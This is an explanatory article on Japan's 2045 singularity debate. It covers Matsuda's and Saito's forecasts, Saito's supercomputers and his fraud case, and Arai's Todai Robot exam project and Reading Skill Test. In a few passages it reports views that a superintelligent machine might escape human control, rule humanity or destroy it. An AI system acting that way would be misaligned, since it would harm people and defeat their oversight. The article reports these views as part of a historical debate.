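# Japan's 2045 singularity debate: Matsuda and Saito against Arai and Nishigaki

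## How 2045 became a public question in Japan

The 2045 problem (2045年問題) is the Japanese name for the question of whether artificial intelligence will overtake humanity around 2045, and what would follow if it did. The date comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. Between about 2013 and 2016 the question spread in Japan from a small circle of enthusiasts to bookshops, television and ministry study groups. The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda and the supercomputer builder Motoaki Saito said AI would overtake humanity, perhaps well before 2045. The mathematician Noriko Arai and the information theorist Toru Nishigaki disagreed, each for different reasons.

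### Singularity, AGI, superintelligence

The overtaking is usually called the technological singularity, or just the singularity. Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題*, a conference paper that shares its title with his popular book, defined it as the point at which the ability of computers far exceeds that of humans, and after which nobody can predict history. Kurzweil never gave a strict definition, as the literary scholar Yutaka Kimoto points out in *「フランケンシュタイン・コンプレックス」再考* (The "Frankenstein Complex" Reconsidered). Kurzweil wrote of the moment when human technology and human intelligence merge, and of human intelligence growing trillions of times over by fusing with non-biological intelligence. In his version people go through the singularity too, as partly artificial beings, while Matsuda's definition involves no such merger.

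Masahiko Tsukamoto, a computer scientist at Kobe University, gave the standard reason why history should become unpredictable at that point in *編集にあたって* (2015) (From the Editor). Once a machine is more intelligent than people, it can take over the work of advancing science and technology. Progress, which had moved at the pace of human researchers, then speeds up sharply, and problems that looked hopeless are solved within a few years. Tsukamoto thought most people had at some time imagined a machine cleverer than themselves but had overlooked this acceleration, which he considered inevitable once such a machine existed.

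An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the general abilities of a human, rather than one built for a single task such as chess. Matsuda treated AGI as another name for "strong AI", a term he took from the philosopher John Searle and explained, in simple terms, as AI that has consciousness. Matsuda noted that Searle himself doubted a machine could be conscious. Treating the two terms as equivalent is convenient but can mislead, because a machine might match people at every task without being conscious. Rejecting machine consciousness is therefore not enough to rule out machines with human-level abilities.

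Superintelligence is the step above. In his article for the magazine special issue *人類とICTの未来* (Future of Human and ICT) (2014), Matsuda used the word for an AI whose capacity exceeds that of all humans combined. Kumon and Hagi (2016), in the think-tank report *AIをどう見るか* (How Should We See AI?), required only that the machine surpass the human level, possibly with a free will of its own.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

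Kurzweil's forecast starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Tokuda (2015), in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* (Points at Issue over the Singularity), gave the doubling time as 18 months. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/1.5) over *t* years, or about a hundredfold in ten years and ten billionfold in fifty.

The law of accelerating returns is the much larger claim that technical progress as a whole grows exponentially. Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University who had interviewed Kurzweil for the public broadcaster NHK, explained how it is supposed to work. Each innovation helps bring about the next one sooner. When a technique nears its limit, engineers move to another, as they did from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected some successor to the silicon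 chip to continue the trend, so an end to Moore's law would not refute him. His evidence was a logarithmic chart that ran from the beginnings of life through farming and printing to the computer. Tokuda remarked that the chart persuades by eye, which is a weakness because the shape of the line depends a good deal on which milestones are chosen.

Kurzweil drew two dates from the law. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by about 2029. In this test, a judge converses with an unseen human and an unseen machine and tries to tell them apart. According to Matsuda, Kurzweil took a pass to mean that the machine was conscious. Matsuda advised readers not to hold Kurzweil too strictly to the year.

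The second date is 2045, and for this one Kurzweil supplied some arithmetic. Tsukamoto quoted the passage from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By the middle of the 2040s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second. The world would be spending about 10^12 dollars a year on such computing, a billion times as much, which makes 10^35 calculations per second of new capacity annually. Kurzweil put that at about a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. Working backwards, he must have valued the whole of humanity at roughly 10^26 calculations per second, or 10^16 a head for ten billion people in round numbers. (The multiple grew in the telling. Matsuda (2012), in *技術的特異点*, an article for a science museum, reported Kurzweil's mid-century figure as more than a trillion times.)

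The calculation behind the 2045 date measures a mind by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. If that is the wrong measure, hardware could improve exactly as Kurzweil predicted without bringing the intelligence he forecast for 2045.

### From translation to boom

*The Singularity Is Near* came out in Japanese in 2007, under a title that means "Birth of the Posthuman" and leaves out the word singularity. For some years the idea stayed among researchers, engineers and a few business people. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), from the advertising company Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, says the idea strongly influenced the thirty-year vision that the technology group SoftBank released in 2010.

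Matsuda wrote for a wider public. His museum article of July 2012 briefly introduced Kurzweil's ideas, and he followed it with a pocket-sized paperback, *2045年問題* (2013), subtitled "The Day Computers Surpass Humankind". The National Diet Library dates the book to January 2013, and Matsuda's own paper also says 2013. The 2012 date found in the press is probably wrong, or else refers to copies on sale shortly before the official month. According to the contents list at NIFS, a fusion research institute, the first chapter explains the singularity through popular science fiction (*2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Ghost in the Shell* and *The Matrix*), and the second turns to supercomputers.

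Deep learning is a method of training many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large numbers of examples. Its successes set off what Japanese writers call the third AI boom, after earlier ones that began in the 1950s and the 1980s, and Kurzweil's date spread with it. In a June 2015 talk, *シンギュラリティの最新動向* (Latest Trends in the Singularity), Masayuki Hiroguchi, a security engineer at Ricoh Japan, listed signs of the growing interest. NHK had broadcast a series on the future, *NEXT WORLD*, in January. From February the communications ministry ran a study group on increasingly intelligent information technology. In May the industry ministry and its research institute devoted four fifths of a robotics programme to AI. Hiroguchi's own working group on the singularity, at an association for network security, had been meeting since March 2014.

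It is hard to say how widely the public knew the idea by then. In October 2014 Tsukamoto complained that it was fairly familiar in the West but not in Japan, where it received hardly any research money. A year later Fumi Nito of the advertising firm Dentsu guessed that far more people recognised the number 2045 than two years before, but this was an impression, not based on a survey. A column for IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, still described the hypothesis as not widely known, though its author had been encouraged to find schoolchildren discussing it on social media. Kimoto credits an abridged translation of Kurzweil's book with spreading the idea. NHK's publishing house issued it in 2016, this time under the title *シンギュラリティは近い* (The Singularity Is Near). These accounts are consistent if engineers and marketing people knew the idea by 2015 and general readers learned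 of it a year or so later.

Despite the boom, specialists did not necessarily agree with Kurzweil. Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues (2016), in *人工知能と倫理* (Artificial Intelligence and Ethics), reported the discussions of the Japanese AI society's ethics committee. They wrote that fear of AI centred on a machine that improves itself beyond human control, and that nobody had a workable method for building one with the technology of the time. Most of the experts on the committee dismissed the danger, but the committee added that experts had previously misjudged what technology can do and that the risk deserved serious thought.

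### "Only 30 years until the singularity?"

The fullest single record of opinion at the start of the boom is a special issue that Tsukamoto edited for the Information Processing Society of Japan, titled in English *Future of Human and ICT: Only 30 Years until the Singularity?* It is dated January 2015, thirty years before 2045, and the society put it online on 15 December 2014. Fourteen people wrote it. The first half contains explanatory articles and the second contains shorter opinions, with philosophers and science-fiction writers joining the AI researchers. One prompt for the project was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about the singularity that Tsukamoto thought was too focused on entertainment to make anyone think hard about the subject.

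Hiroguchi was among those most confident that the singularity would come. In *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* (2015) (The Business Impact of the Singularity), he accepted that people could debate whether it would be welcome, but said there was "no room for debate" about whether it would happen, because America and Europe were rushing towards it. He warned that Japan had started late, and gave the example of India, which he said lost the industrial revolution to Britain and spent nearly 300 years behind. He expected this to be humanity's last revolution, with no second chance for the losers. He thought superintelligence would take on unsolved problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and do much of the work of engineers, doctors and teachers. His argument for certainty is weak, because countries can race towards a technology without being able to achieve it by 2045. Hiroguchi's aim was to urge Japanese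 companies to join the race, and he could have done that by arguing only that the singularity was a serious possibility.

In a nearby article, "Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence", Matsuda reported that many researchers expected the singularity around 2045, and he discussed its dangers as well as its promise.

Tokuda was sympathetic to the technology but doubted the timetable, because he did not believe that society changes exponentially. Engineers could already build robots that walked on two legs, but Japanese traffic law recognised only "vehicles", so anyone who wanted to run a robot on a public road had to fit it with brake lights and indicators. Self-driving cars needed new licences, new insurance and a way to certify their software. Kurzweil did not share this worry. After their interview he wrote a single word, "Accelerating", on a card for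 Tokuda. Tokuda's objection is a good one to predictions of when society will be transformed, but a weaker one to predictions of when a machine will be built, since a laboratory can build a very capable system long before the law covers it.

The philosopher-scientist Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University was not troubled by the singularity. The official English title of his book *シンギュラリティ* (2015) is "Singularity: Nothing Changes", and the Japanese subtitle means roughly "without budging an inch". He argued that a machine can beat a person only where both are judged on the same scale of value. Repetitive calculation has such a scale, but when two people eat the same grilled saury, their sensations differ and neither is better.

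Gunji then tried to show that the brain works partly outside the scale. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior hypothesis and revises it using data. When stimuli arrive in a continuous stream, he argued, the brain also has to work in the other direction, remaking the prior by adopting a different way of approximating the data. No rule determines which way it must adopt. A programmer can model this process, but the result is only one possible model, a metaphor for somebody's judgement rather than a replacement for it. He accepted that machine intelligence would intrude on society, but he saw no cause for gloom because living things cope with intrusions from outside every day.

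Gunji and Hiroguchi hardly contradict each other, because they used the word "singularity" for different subjects. Gunji was writing about what it is to be someone, and Hiroguchi about what machines will be able to do. A computer can take over the design office where a person works while that person goes on tasting fish in a way no computer replaces.

### Four authors and their books

The astrophysicist Takuya Matsuda wrote about the singularity from Einstein, a non-profit organisation in Kyoto. His main book on the subject is *2045年問題*.

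Motoaki Saito was president of PEZY Computing, whose machines took the top three places in the 2015 Green500, a world ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. His main book, *エクサスケールの衝撃* (The Impact of Exascale, 2015), describes in 587 pages what would follow from computers that perform at least 10^18 operations a second.

Toru Nishigaki is an information theorist who has followed AI research since the 1980s. Hitachi's *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* (Discern the True Potential of AI) recommends his cool view of the AI boom to its readers. His main books on the question are *ビッグデータと人工知能* (Big Data and Artificial Intelligence, 2016) and *AI原論* (Principles of AI, 2018).

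Noriko Arai is a mathematical logician at the National Institute of Informatics. From 2011 she led the Todai Robot Project, which tested whether an AI could pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam. Her main book, *AI vs.教科書が読めない子どもたち* (AI vs. Children Who Can't Read Textbooks, 2018), has a chapter called "Singularity is Science Fiction" and sold more than 300,000 copies, according to its publisher.

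The believers mostly published first. Matsuda's paperback came out in January 2013 and Saito's long book in January 2015, the same month as the special issue. In January 2017 Saito's publisher brought out an abridgement, *プレ・シンギュラリティ* (The Pre-Singularity), named after the earlier upheaval he expected supercomputers to cause. That November he and the economist Tomohiro Inoue published *人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか* (Will Artificial Intelligence End Capitalism?). Arai's book appeared in February 2018, and *AI原論* came out the same year.

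Matsuda and Saito do not appear to have debated Arai or Nishigaki, either in person or by name in print, though one may have replied to another in passing in a lecture or interview. Nishigaki's opponent in *AI原論* is Kurzweil, and Yamamoto's chapter-by-chapter review of the book doesn't mention Matsuda, Saito, or even Arai, who was on Nishigaki's side. Arai took the question to live audiences, including a Fujitsu user group in 2018, where she described how machine learning works and asked whether it could lead to a singularity. The believers had their own forums, including the Tokyo Singularity Summit in September 2015. Because the debate took place mostly in separate books and talks, the four seldom had to agree on definitions, and they may have been answering different questions.

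## Matsuda and Saito: why they expected the singularity soon

Matsuda took his dates from Kurzweil, but he began his case with resource depletion. In a conference paper with the English title *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (Matsuda, 2014), he attributed modern prosperity to fossil fuels and mined resources. He expected these to run out within decades, because China, India and other populous countries were developing fast and the Earth is too small for everyone to live as people in rich countries do. He dismissed a sustainable society running on renewable energy as a pipe dream, arguing that the universe and human society are both dynamic systems, which never settle into a steady state.

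That left two main outcomes. Industrial civilisation might collapse by the end of the century and send people back to a second Stone Age, or humanity might become a different kind of being, which Matsuda called "Transcendent man". The singularity would be the moment of that change. He also thought humanity might die out.

The resource argument explains why Matsuda cared about the singularity better than it explains why he expected it. A society can keep changing for centuries without collapsing or becoming superhuman, and an oil shortage does not make an intelligent machine easier to build. Matsuda relied on Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns for the timing.

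### From the smartphone to an artificial child

Matsuda expected intelligence amplification, in which people join their minds to narrow AI, to come long before anyone built a conscious machine. He thought this had started with books, which store memory outside the head, and had continued with search engines and smartphones. Smart glasses would come next, showing a virtual secretary in the wearer's view. Computers were far better than people at calculation and memory but poor at recognising patterns and at intuitive reasoning, so the two worked well together. His example was chess, where he said a human and a computer playing together beat either one alone.

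The division of labour between humans and machines did not last, and if Matsuda was wrong about it, it was because he underestimated the machines. According to Dentsu-ho, the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo told the Tokyo Singularity Summit in September 2015 that Microsoft's image-recognition system had reached an error rate of 4.9% that February, against 5.1% for humans. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

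For the next stage, Matsuda borrowed from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 starts out as ignorant as a baby and has to be taught. He proposed raising an AGI the same way. Because human babies learn by crawling about and putting objects in their mouths, he wanted the machine to have a body too, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world. He thought an AGI raised this way would develop an intelligence like ours.

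The machine's upbringing would also give it its values. Matsuda wrote that facts are the same whoever teaches them, but that judgements about what is beautiful, joyful or right have no absolute standard, and children probably form their values in conversation with their parents. He therefore expected an AI raised by Westerners to have Christian values, and one raised by the Chinese to put China at the centre of the world. He thought either would be bad for Japan, so Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit".

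The national stereotypes are crude, but the point is good, and it doesn't depend on the machine having a childhood. Today's language models learned mostly from text, but their developers still have to decide which behaviour to reward, which gives them some of the influence Matsuda gave to the parents.

### Unemployment, extinction and a poor Japan

Matsuda wanted the singularity but was gloomy about much of what it might bring. He counted two earlier waves of technological unemployment, one in the industrial revolution and another when industrial robots spread in the 1980s. He expected AI to cause a third, in which ordinary office workers would this time lose their jobs along with drivers and labourers. He cited a forecast that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s. New jobs had followed both earlier waves, but he thought this one would move too fast for people to retrain.

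In principle, cheap production could let everyone live without working, as communists had once dreamed. Matsuda saw a small number of people taking the gains instead, and he thought reforming society would be extremely hard. In a column for University Journal Online, he described the future he preferred, in which machines do the work that slaves did in ancient Greece and Rome and people spend their time on learning, sport and hobbies.

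Matsuda offered guesses about the period after the singularity, since by his own definition nobody can predict it. Kurzweil hoped that some people would upload their minds to computers and become immortal, but Matsuda raised the possibility that machines would rule humanity or wipe it out. He wrote that the American military was already developing drones and combat robots, and that nobody could guarantee they would not malfunction. He also described the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's view that people could build a machine 10^24 times as intelligent as a human, and that it would destroy humanity and perhaps create a new universe. Matsuda, an astrophysicist, added that creating a universe is possible in principle, given enough energy.

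By the time of the Tokyo summit, Matsuda's most urgent fear was for countries that failed to achieve the singularity. He said they would sink to the level of developing nations, while those that achieved it would become immensely powerful. WIRED Japan held the summit on 29 September 2015 with the industry ministry's support, and more than 600 people came. Matsuda repeated Kurzweil's timetable, with AGI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher who also spoke there, said the median expert forecasts were later, at 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence.

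His evidence was research spending, and his figures vary. Dentsu-ho reported that at the summit he put the ratio of investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at 100:10:1. In the University Journal column, from about the same time, he gave a ratio of 1000:100:1 for large American companies, Western governments and Japan. He estimated there that the companies were spending about a trillion yen a year, which would put Japan at about a billion. Japan's education ministry had just asked for a much larger AI budget, but he reckoned that this would still leave the country behind by 100 to 1. The two ratios compare different groups, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither is a careful measurement. Matsuda concluded from both that Japan could not win by spending and needed some cheaper advantage, which he thought he had found in Motoaki Saito.

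### Saito's doublings

Saito started out as a radiologist and founded a medical-equipment company in Silicon Valley before he turned to supercomputers. His machines sit in tanks of liquid coolant, which lets engineers pack the processors tightly. He told the summit that, with enough money, he could build an exascale computer by 2020, a hundred times faster than the K computer, then Japan's fastest machine.

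Saito argued from the growth of computing power. By Saito's figures, computers in 2011 were one trillion times as powerful as the first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, and at the same pace would be 1,126 trillion times as powerful by 2021. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion and 2^50 is about 1,126 trillion, Saito was assuming that performance doubled every year. The second figure looks exact only because Saito calculated it from that assumption.

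It is not clear what Saito meant by performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew only about a millionfold, from 2,300 on the 4004 to about 2.6 billion on a large Intel server chip of 2011, or 20 doublings in 40 years. The 4004 carried out about 90,000 simple instructions a second, while Saito's own PEZY-SC processor of 2014 could do 1.5 trillion high-precision operations, about 17 million times as many. Each of those operations would have taken the 4004 hundreds of instructions, so a fairer ratio might be in the billions, still far short of a trillion. Saito could have got closer by comparing a single 1971 chip with an entire supercomputer, but the K computer had more than 80,000 processors, so the ratio would partly reflect the number of chips rather than how much each chip had improved.

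His forecast for the following decade is easier to check, because ten annual doublings amount to a 1,024-fold increase. In November 2011 the world's fastest ranked supercomputer, the K computer, ran at 10.5 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). Ten years later the fastest was its successor, Fugaku, at 442 petaflops, a 42-fold increase.

Saito himself had evidence of the slowdown. In *進化し続ける液浸冷却スパコン「Shoubu（菖蒲）」の現在と将来構想* (The Present State and Future Plans of the Evolving Immersion-Cooled Supercomputer Shoubu), a 2016 talk, he headed one slide with the remark that supercomputer performance was growing more slowly. He also described his troubles with Shoubu, which he had installed at the research institute Riken. Its power supplies kept shutting down during large calculations, and he had to spend a year and replace nearly all the hardware to get its 1,280 processors running stably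 together. Even his plans fell short of doubling performance every year. His slides for a symposium in March 2017 show his processors going from 1.5 teraflops in 2014 to 52.5 in 2020, a factor of 35, where annual doubling would have given 64.

### A brain in 800 cubic centimetres

Saito also wanted to build a machine on the scale of a brain. He called the ability of one person "1H" and set out to reach 1H in something the size of a human. He told the summit that engineers could, in theory, fit the equivalent of a brain's neurons and synapses into 800 cubic centimetres, less than a litre. Matsuda's column describes what is evidently the same project, with 100 billion processing cores for the neurons and 100 trillion connections between them for the synapses.

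Saito planned to fit so much into so little space by grinding silicon wafers extremely thin and stacking the chips. Stacked chips normally exchange data through metal wires that run vertically through the silicon, but Saito planned to have his do so wirelessly, using a technique from Keio University called magnetic coupling.

The PEZY-SC had 1,024 cores on 412 square millimetres of silicon, so 100 billion cores would take about 98 million such chips. To fit into 800 cubic centimetres, each chip would have to be about 20 nanometres thick, thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper, and there would be no room for coolant. He must have had much simpler cores in mind, and he said the machine would need entirely new techniques.

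### Where would the program come from?

Even with a finished brain-scale machine, engineers would have needed to know which neurons to connect and how strongly, and they couldn't work this out from the fact that a brain has 100 trillion synapses. Yuji Ichisugi, who was trying to reproduce the brain's workings at a national research institute, told the same summit that the two obstacles to human-like AI were working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the cost of computation. Saito's hardware addressed only the second of these.

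Matsuda and Saito both knew that faster hardware alone would not produce intelligence. Matsuda told the audience that since Saito would build the hardware, he wanted young people to create the software. In his 2017 slides, Saito conceded that a mouse's brain would not become more intelligent by running 100 times faster. He replied that a faster computer can also carry out calculations that are 100 times more complex. That is true, but someone still has to know which calculation to run.

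Deep learning has since provided a better answer than either man gave. Engineers write a learning procedure, and training produces most of the program. Larger networks trained with more computing power have generally performed better, so more hardware does help produce the program. The learning procedure still has to come from elsewhere, and the most important one, the Transformer design behind today's language models, came from researchers at Google in 2017.

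Nakashima and Tsuda (2025) argued in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* (The Evolution of AI Systems Is Faster than Exponential) that Kurzweil underestimated progress because he treated a program as having a fixed size, which a denser chip simply runs faster. A chip with *N* times the density can also hold a program *N* times as large, which in their view handles more than *N* times as much information. If each part of the chip communicates only with its neighbours, as in the graphics processors that run Transformers, signals also travel a shorter distance and speed rises by a factor of √*N*. They concluded that overall progress is the exponential of an exponential.

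The conclusion does not follow from these two gains alone. Multiplying a capacity of *N* by a speed of √*N* gives *N*^1.5, and if *N* grows exponentially, so does *N*^1.5, just faster. Growth would be an exponential of an exponential only if a program's usefulness grew exponentially with its size. That is a strong assumption, since a program can be twice as long and no better. Again, the larger program would have to be written, even with enough capacity to hold it.

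### Hypotheses by machine

Saito did have one idea about how computers would produce knowledge their makers lacked. In a 2016 interview he pointed to gravitational waves, which physicists had predicted a century earlier but could not confirm until they built sensitive enough instruments. He thought the need for this kind of testing held science back. He expected an AI chip 1,000 times faster than those of the day to find patterns too complex for people to see and turn them into enormous numbers of hypotheses, which supercomputers would test in simulated experiments. Perhaps one in a hundred or one in ten thousand would survive, and people would not understand many of those. He planned to finish the chip in 2018 and start this cycle of generating and testing hypotheses in 2019, and he expected it to lead eventually to a unified theory of the forces of nature.

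His 2017 slides give a more modest example, in which researchers build a whole fusion reactor inside a computer and improve it through repeated simulation. This works to the extent that physicists already know the equations governing the reactor. The method is much less suited to a unified theory, because a simulation works out the consequences of whatever laws its programmers put in and can't establish that nature obeys them. Physicists would still need instruments like the ones that detected gravitational waves.

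Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof without an experiment. One machine can propose proofs and another can reject the bad ones, even when a proof is too long for a person to read. But the second machine is a proof checker, not the exascale simulator Saito had in mind. We would also learn little from success in mathematics about how quickly the same loop could work in physics or medicine, where researchers have to test ideas against what happens in the world.

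### Saito's dates and his machines

Saito imagined the pre-singularity (前特異点) as a time when next-generation supercomputers would raise productivity without limit, transform medicine and free people from the problems of making a living. He expected a country's power to then equal the ability of its supercomputers, so the supercomputer rankings alarmed him. His 2017 slides show that China had 37 of the world's top 500 machines in June 2015 and 168 a year later, while Japan fell from 40 to 29.

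Saito kept moving his predicted dates earlier. In his 2015 book he expected an exascale computer by 2020 and the pre-singularity about ten years after that. In the 2016 interview he called this timetable a little old and said he now expected exascale in 2018, a good chance of the pre-singularity by 2025, and the singularity in 2030, fifteen years ahead of Kurzweil's date. In a flyer, Fujitsu Marketing (2017) credited Saito with inventing the concept of the pre-singularity and told business people that its effects might reach markets in as little as three to five years.

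The hardware forecast was the first to fail. In slides from March 2017, Saito called 100 petaflops technically possible that year and an exaflop, ten times more, possible in 2018. His largest machine, Gyoukou, reached fourth place in the world ranking of November 2017, but at about 19 petaflops, roughly a fiftieth of exascale. The first computer to pass an exaflop on the standard ranking was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, in May 2022. Another Oak Ridge machine, Summit, had exceeded 10^18 operations a second in 2018 on a genetics problem by using lower-precision arithmetic, so Saito's date was right on the loosest definition, although the machine was not his.

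By then Saito was in court. Tokyo prosecutors had arrested him and a colleague, Daisuke Suzuki, on 5 December 2017, on suspicion of padding expenses to obtain 431 million yen in state subsidies (The Japan Times, 2017). In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court put the fraud at about 653 million yen and gave Suzuki a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years. The judge in Suzuki's case found that Saito had given the instructions to inflate the costs (The Japan Times, 2018), but Saito's own trial was still going on. That April, after months of operation, Gyoukou had been removed from the marine research agency that housed it.

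It is hard to say how far Saito's engineering would have progressed without the arrest, though he was already well behind his own schedule by then. His company, PEZY Computing, survived the scandal and announced in June 2025 that its processors could run PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. It also said it wanted to promote generative AI in healthcare.

2025 passed without the unlimited productivity or freedom from the need to earn a living that Saito expected from the pre-singularity. Late hardware does not explain the miss, because exascale computers had been running for three years by then. His date for the singularity, 2030, is still open. In the 2016 interview he admitted that when he wrote his book he had not imagined AI would advance so fast, and AI was the reason his later dates were so much bolder. If the singularity does come by 2030, the speed of AI progress will have contributed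 a good deal more than the exascale machines on which he built his case.

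## Arai: what the University of Tokyo entrance exam was meant to show

Noriko Arai agreed with Matsuda that AI would put many office workers out of a job, and she expected this to happen by about 2030, but she did not think a singularity would follow. She thought the machines would do the work without understanding it, and she used the University of Tokyo entrance exam to test how far a machine could get without understanding.

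### From calculation to "no singularity"

Arai began from her own field, mathematical logic. In her 2018 Fujitsu lecture she traced the computer back to logicians who wanted to write mathematics so precisely that a machine could read it, and to the imaginary machine that Alan Turing designed. AI programs run on descendants of Turing's machine, so they can only calculate functions, which means taking an input and working out an output.

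In a July 2017 paper for the think tank NIRA, Arai and the statistician Koken Ozaki wrote that AI relies on mathematics, such as logic or probability and statistics. Mathematics has no established way of handling what words mean in the real world, so AI built on it can't understand meaning. Arai concluded that such AI would not lead to a singularity.

Their example was a call centre that wants a program to match each customer's question to the nearest entry in a list of standard questions. Ideally the program would measure how close two questions are in meaning, but nobody can define that distance. Engineers instead turn the words of each question into a list of numbers, and the program learns from past data which entries tend to be closest. If its first choice is right 99% of the time, it can handle the calls. At 85%, customers may be dissatisfied, and it is better to show an employee the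 top few candidates.

Arai ruled out more in some texts than in others. She told the Fujitsu audience that, "as a mathematician", she could state flatly that the singularity would not happen, and her publisher's English contents list for her 2018 book includes the heading "The Singularity Will Never Come". In their paper, she and Ozaki concluded only that current theory, with the near-future data and technology based on it, cannot produce an AI that communicates with people, judges situations accurately and solves problems with others. When some readers objected that nobody knows the future, Arai and Ozaki replied that an AI that understands meaning would require a discovery in mathematics, and could appear without one only in science fiction. This leaves a singularity possible after such a discovery, for which they gave no date.

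Even the narrower claim has a gap, because training might produce understanding even if engineers, lacking a mathematical theory of meaning, can't program it directly. Mathematicians have no definition of a cat, yet programs learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs, because training can find a function that nobody knows how to write down.

Arai's second argument was about training data. She said in the lecture that people make the labels by hand, and that data made by humans cannot surpass humans. This seems to conflict with what she and Ozaki had written in a paper the year before, that machines with enough labelled examples often beat people at classification, for instance in authenticating Van Goghs or diagnosing rare diseases. A program that learns from a thousand doctors can make fewer mistakes than any one of them. Language models also learn mostly without hand-made labels,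 since the next word of a text serves as the answer.

### The robot sits the exam

Applicants to the University of Tokyo, or Todai, first take a nationwide multiple-choice test (the Center Test until 2020, the Common Test since) and then the university's own written papers. According to Arai's 2018 slides for Tokyo's education board, the Todai Robot Project aimed to score highly on the multiple-choice test by 2016 and pass the whole exam by 2021. Arai said in the Fujitsu lecture that she wanted to find out what AI could and couldn't do, so that people would know which abilities to develop. She said that getting an AI into the university was never her purpose.

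An exam suited this purpose because about 500,000 final-year pupils prepare for university entrance each year, most of them presumably hoping for white-collar work, and a machine's results can be compared with theirs. Arai and Ozaki added that Japan had little experience of its own to draw on. Its fifth-generation computer project, an attempt to build reasoning machines, had failed. The country had no large AI project after that, and was unprepared for Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing Watson.

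For questions of fact, the basic method resembled a web search. Arai's slides illustrate it with a quiz clue asking for the planet that shares its name with Mozart's last symphony. A program can ignore most of the sentence, search for "Mozart", "last" and "symphony", and return Jupiter without knowing what a planet is. The robot correctly answered more than 80% of true-or-false questions in world history. For Todai's 600-character history essays, it searched textbooks and Wikipedia and pasted the results together. Mathematics needed a different system, which took a question in ordinary Japanese and wrote a full answer without human help.

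Japanese schools report exam results as a deviation score (偏差値), where the average is 50 and one standard deviation is 10 points. On a mock version of Todai's written exam in 2016, the robot scored 76.2 in mathematics for science applicants, which put it in the top 1%, and 51.8 in world history, just above average. The other candidates were mostly people hoping to enter Todai, so the average was high.

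The mock Center Test of June 2016 covered more subjects and a much broader group of pupils.

| Subject (maximum) | National average | Robot | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese (200) | 96.8 | 96 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 54.4 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 46.5 | 59 | 55.5 |
| English, written (200) | 92.9 | 95 | 50.5 |
| English, listening (50) | 26.3 | 14 | 36.2 |
| Physics (100) | 45.8 | 62 | 59.0 |
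| Japanese history (100) | 47.3 | 52 | 52.9 |
| World history (100) | 44.8 | 77 | 66.3 |
| Total (950) | 437.8 | 525 | 57.1 |

A total of 57.1 placed the robot in roughly the top quarter. It had an 80% or better chance of admission to 535 of Japan's 756 universities, which is where the often-repeated figure of 70% comes from. That figure is generous because it counts a university if the robot had that chance in even one course by one admission route. The robot qualified at 512 of 584 private universities, where applicants can often choose routes that favour their best subjects, but at only 23 of the 172 national and public universities and in 53 of their 2,096 departments.

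### Why Arai expected it to fail at Todai

The robot was no better than average at Japanese and written English, and Todai examines both. Arai thought more data would not fix this. In a magazine from the education company Benesse, she wrote that she had concluded the robot could not pass the exam of the most difficult national university. She argued that present and near-future AI gave only statistical answers drawn from big data, so it could not handle highly specific questions or ones unlike any it had seen.

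She and Ozaki gave an example of the reasoning they meant. A text states that Europe lies at a higher latitude than Japan and so has longer summer days, and the reader is asked how Europe's summer nights compare with Japan's. A person knows that a day and a night together last 24 hours, so Europe's nights must be shorter, but the text doesn't mention the 24 hours or the nights. A program that matches words will find "Europe", "summer" and "long" close together, which points to the wrong answer. Programmers could supply the missing fact by hand, but the next question would need a different one. Arai and Ozaki noted that the fifth-generation project had failed to make machines reason like this in general, although expert systems managed it within narrow subjects.

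### The Reading Skill Test

Arai was most disturbed that the machine had outscored most of the pupils without understanding what it read. In 2016 she stepped back from working on the robot to find out whether the pupils understood what they read.

Her group's Reading Skill Test uses passages of about 50 to 200 characters, taken from textbooks and newspapers. The answer is always in the passage or follows from it. The test had six kinds of question at first. Three concern the surface of the text: which words belong together, what a pronoun refers to, and whether two sentences have the same meaning. Arai and Ozaki thought AI could already handle these fairly well, but would need a sudden and dramatic innovation to handle the other three, which ask the reader to draw an inference, match a text to a picture, or recognise an example that fits a definition.

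Test-takers answer different questions, so the researchers can't compare total scores directly. They use item response theory, which estimates an ability *θ* for each person and a difficulty *b* for each question from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on *θ* − *b*. It is 50% when *θ* equals *b* and rises as *θ* increases relative to *b*.

By mid-2017 the group had tested 15,290 people, from sixth-graders to working adults. This table gives the percentage of right answers and, in brackets, the percentage of pupils who did no better than random guessing. The high-school pupils came from schools where almost everyone goes on to university.

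| Question type | Third year, middle school | Third year, high school |
|---|---|---|
| Which words belong together | 64.5 (29.3) | 87.5 (3.0) |
| What a word refers to | 66.8 (24.4) | 86.9 (2.2) |
| Same meaning or different | 74.7 (41.8) | 90.5 (8.5) |
| Inference | 57.9 (49.9) | 74.9 (19.1) |
| Matching a picture | 36.3 (34.5) | 53.2 (4.4) |
| Recognising an example | 33.7 (41.4) | 51.3 (14.3) |

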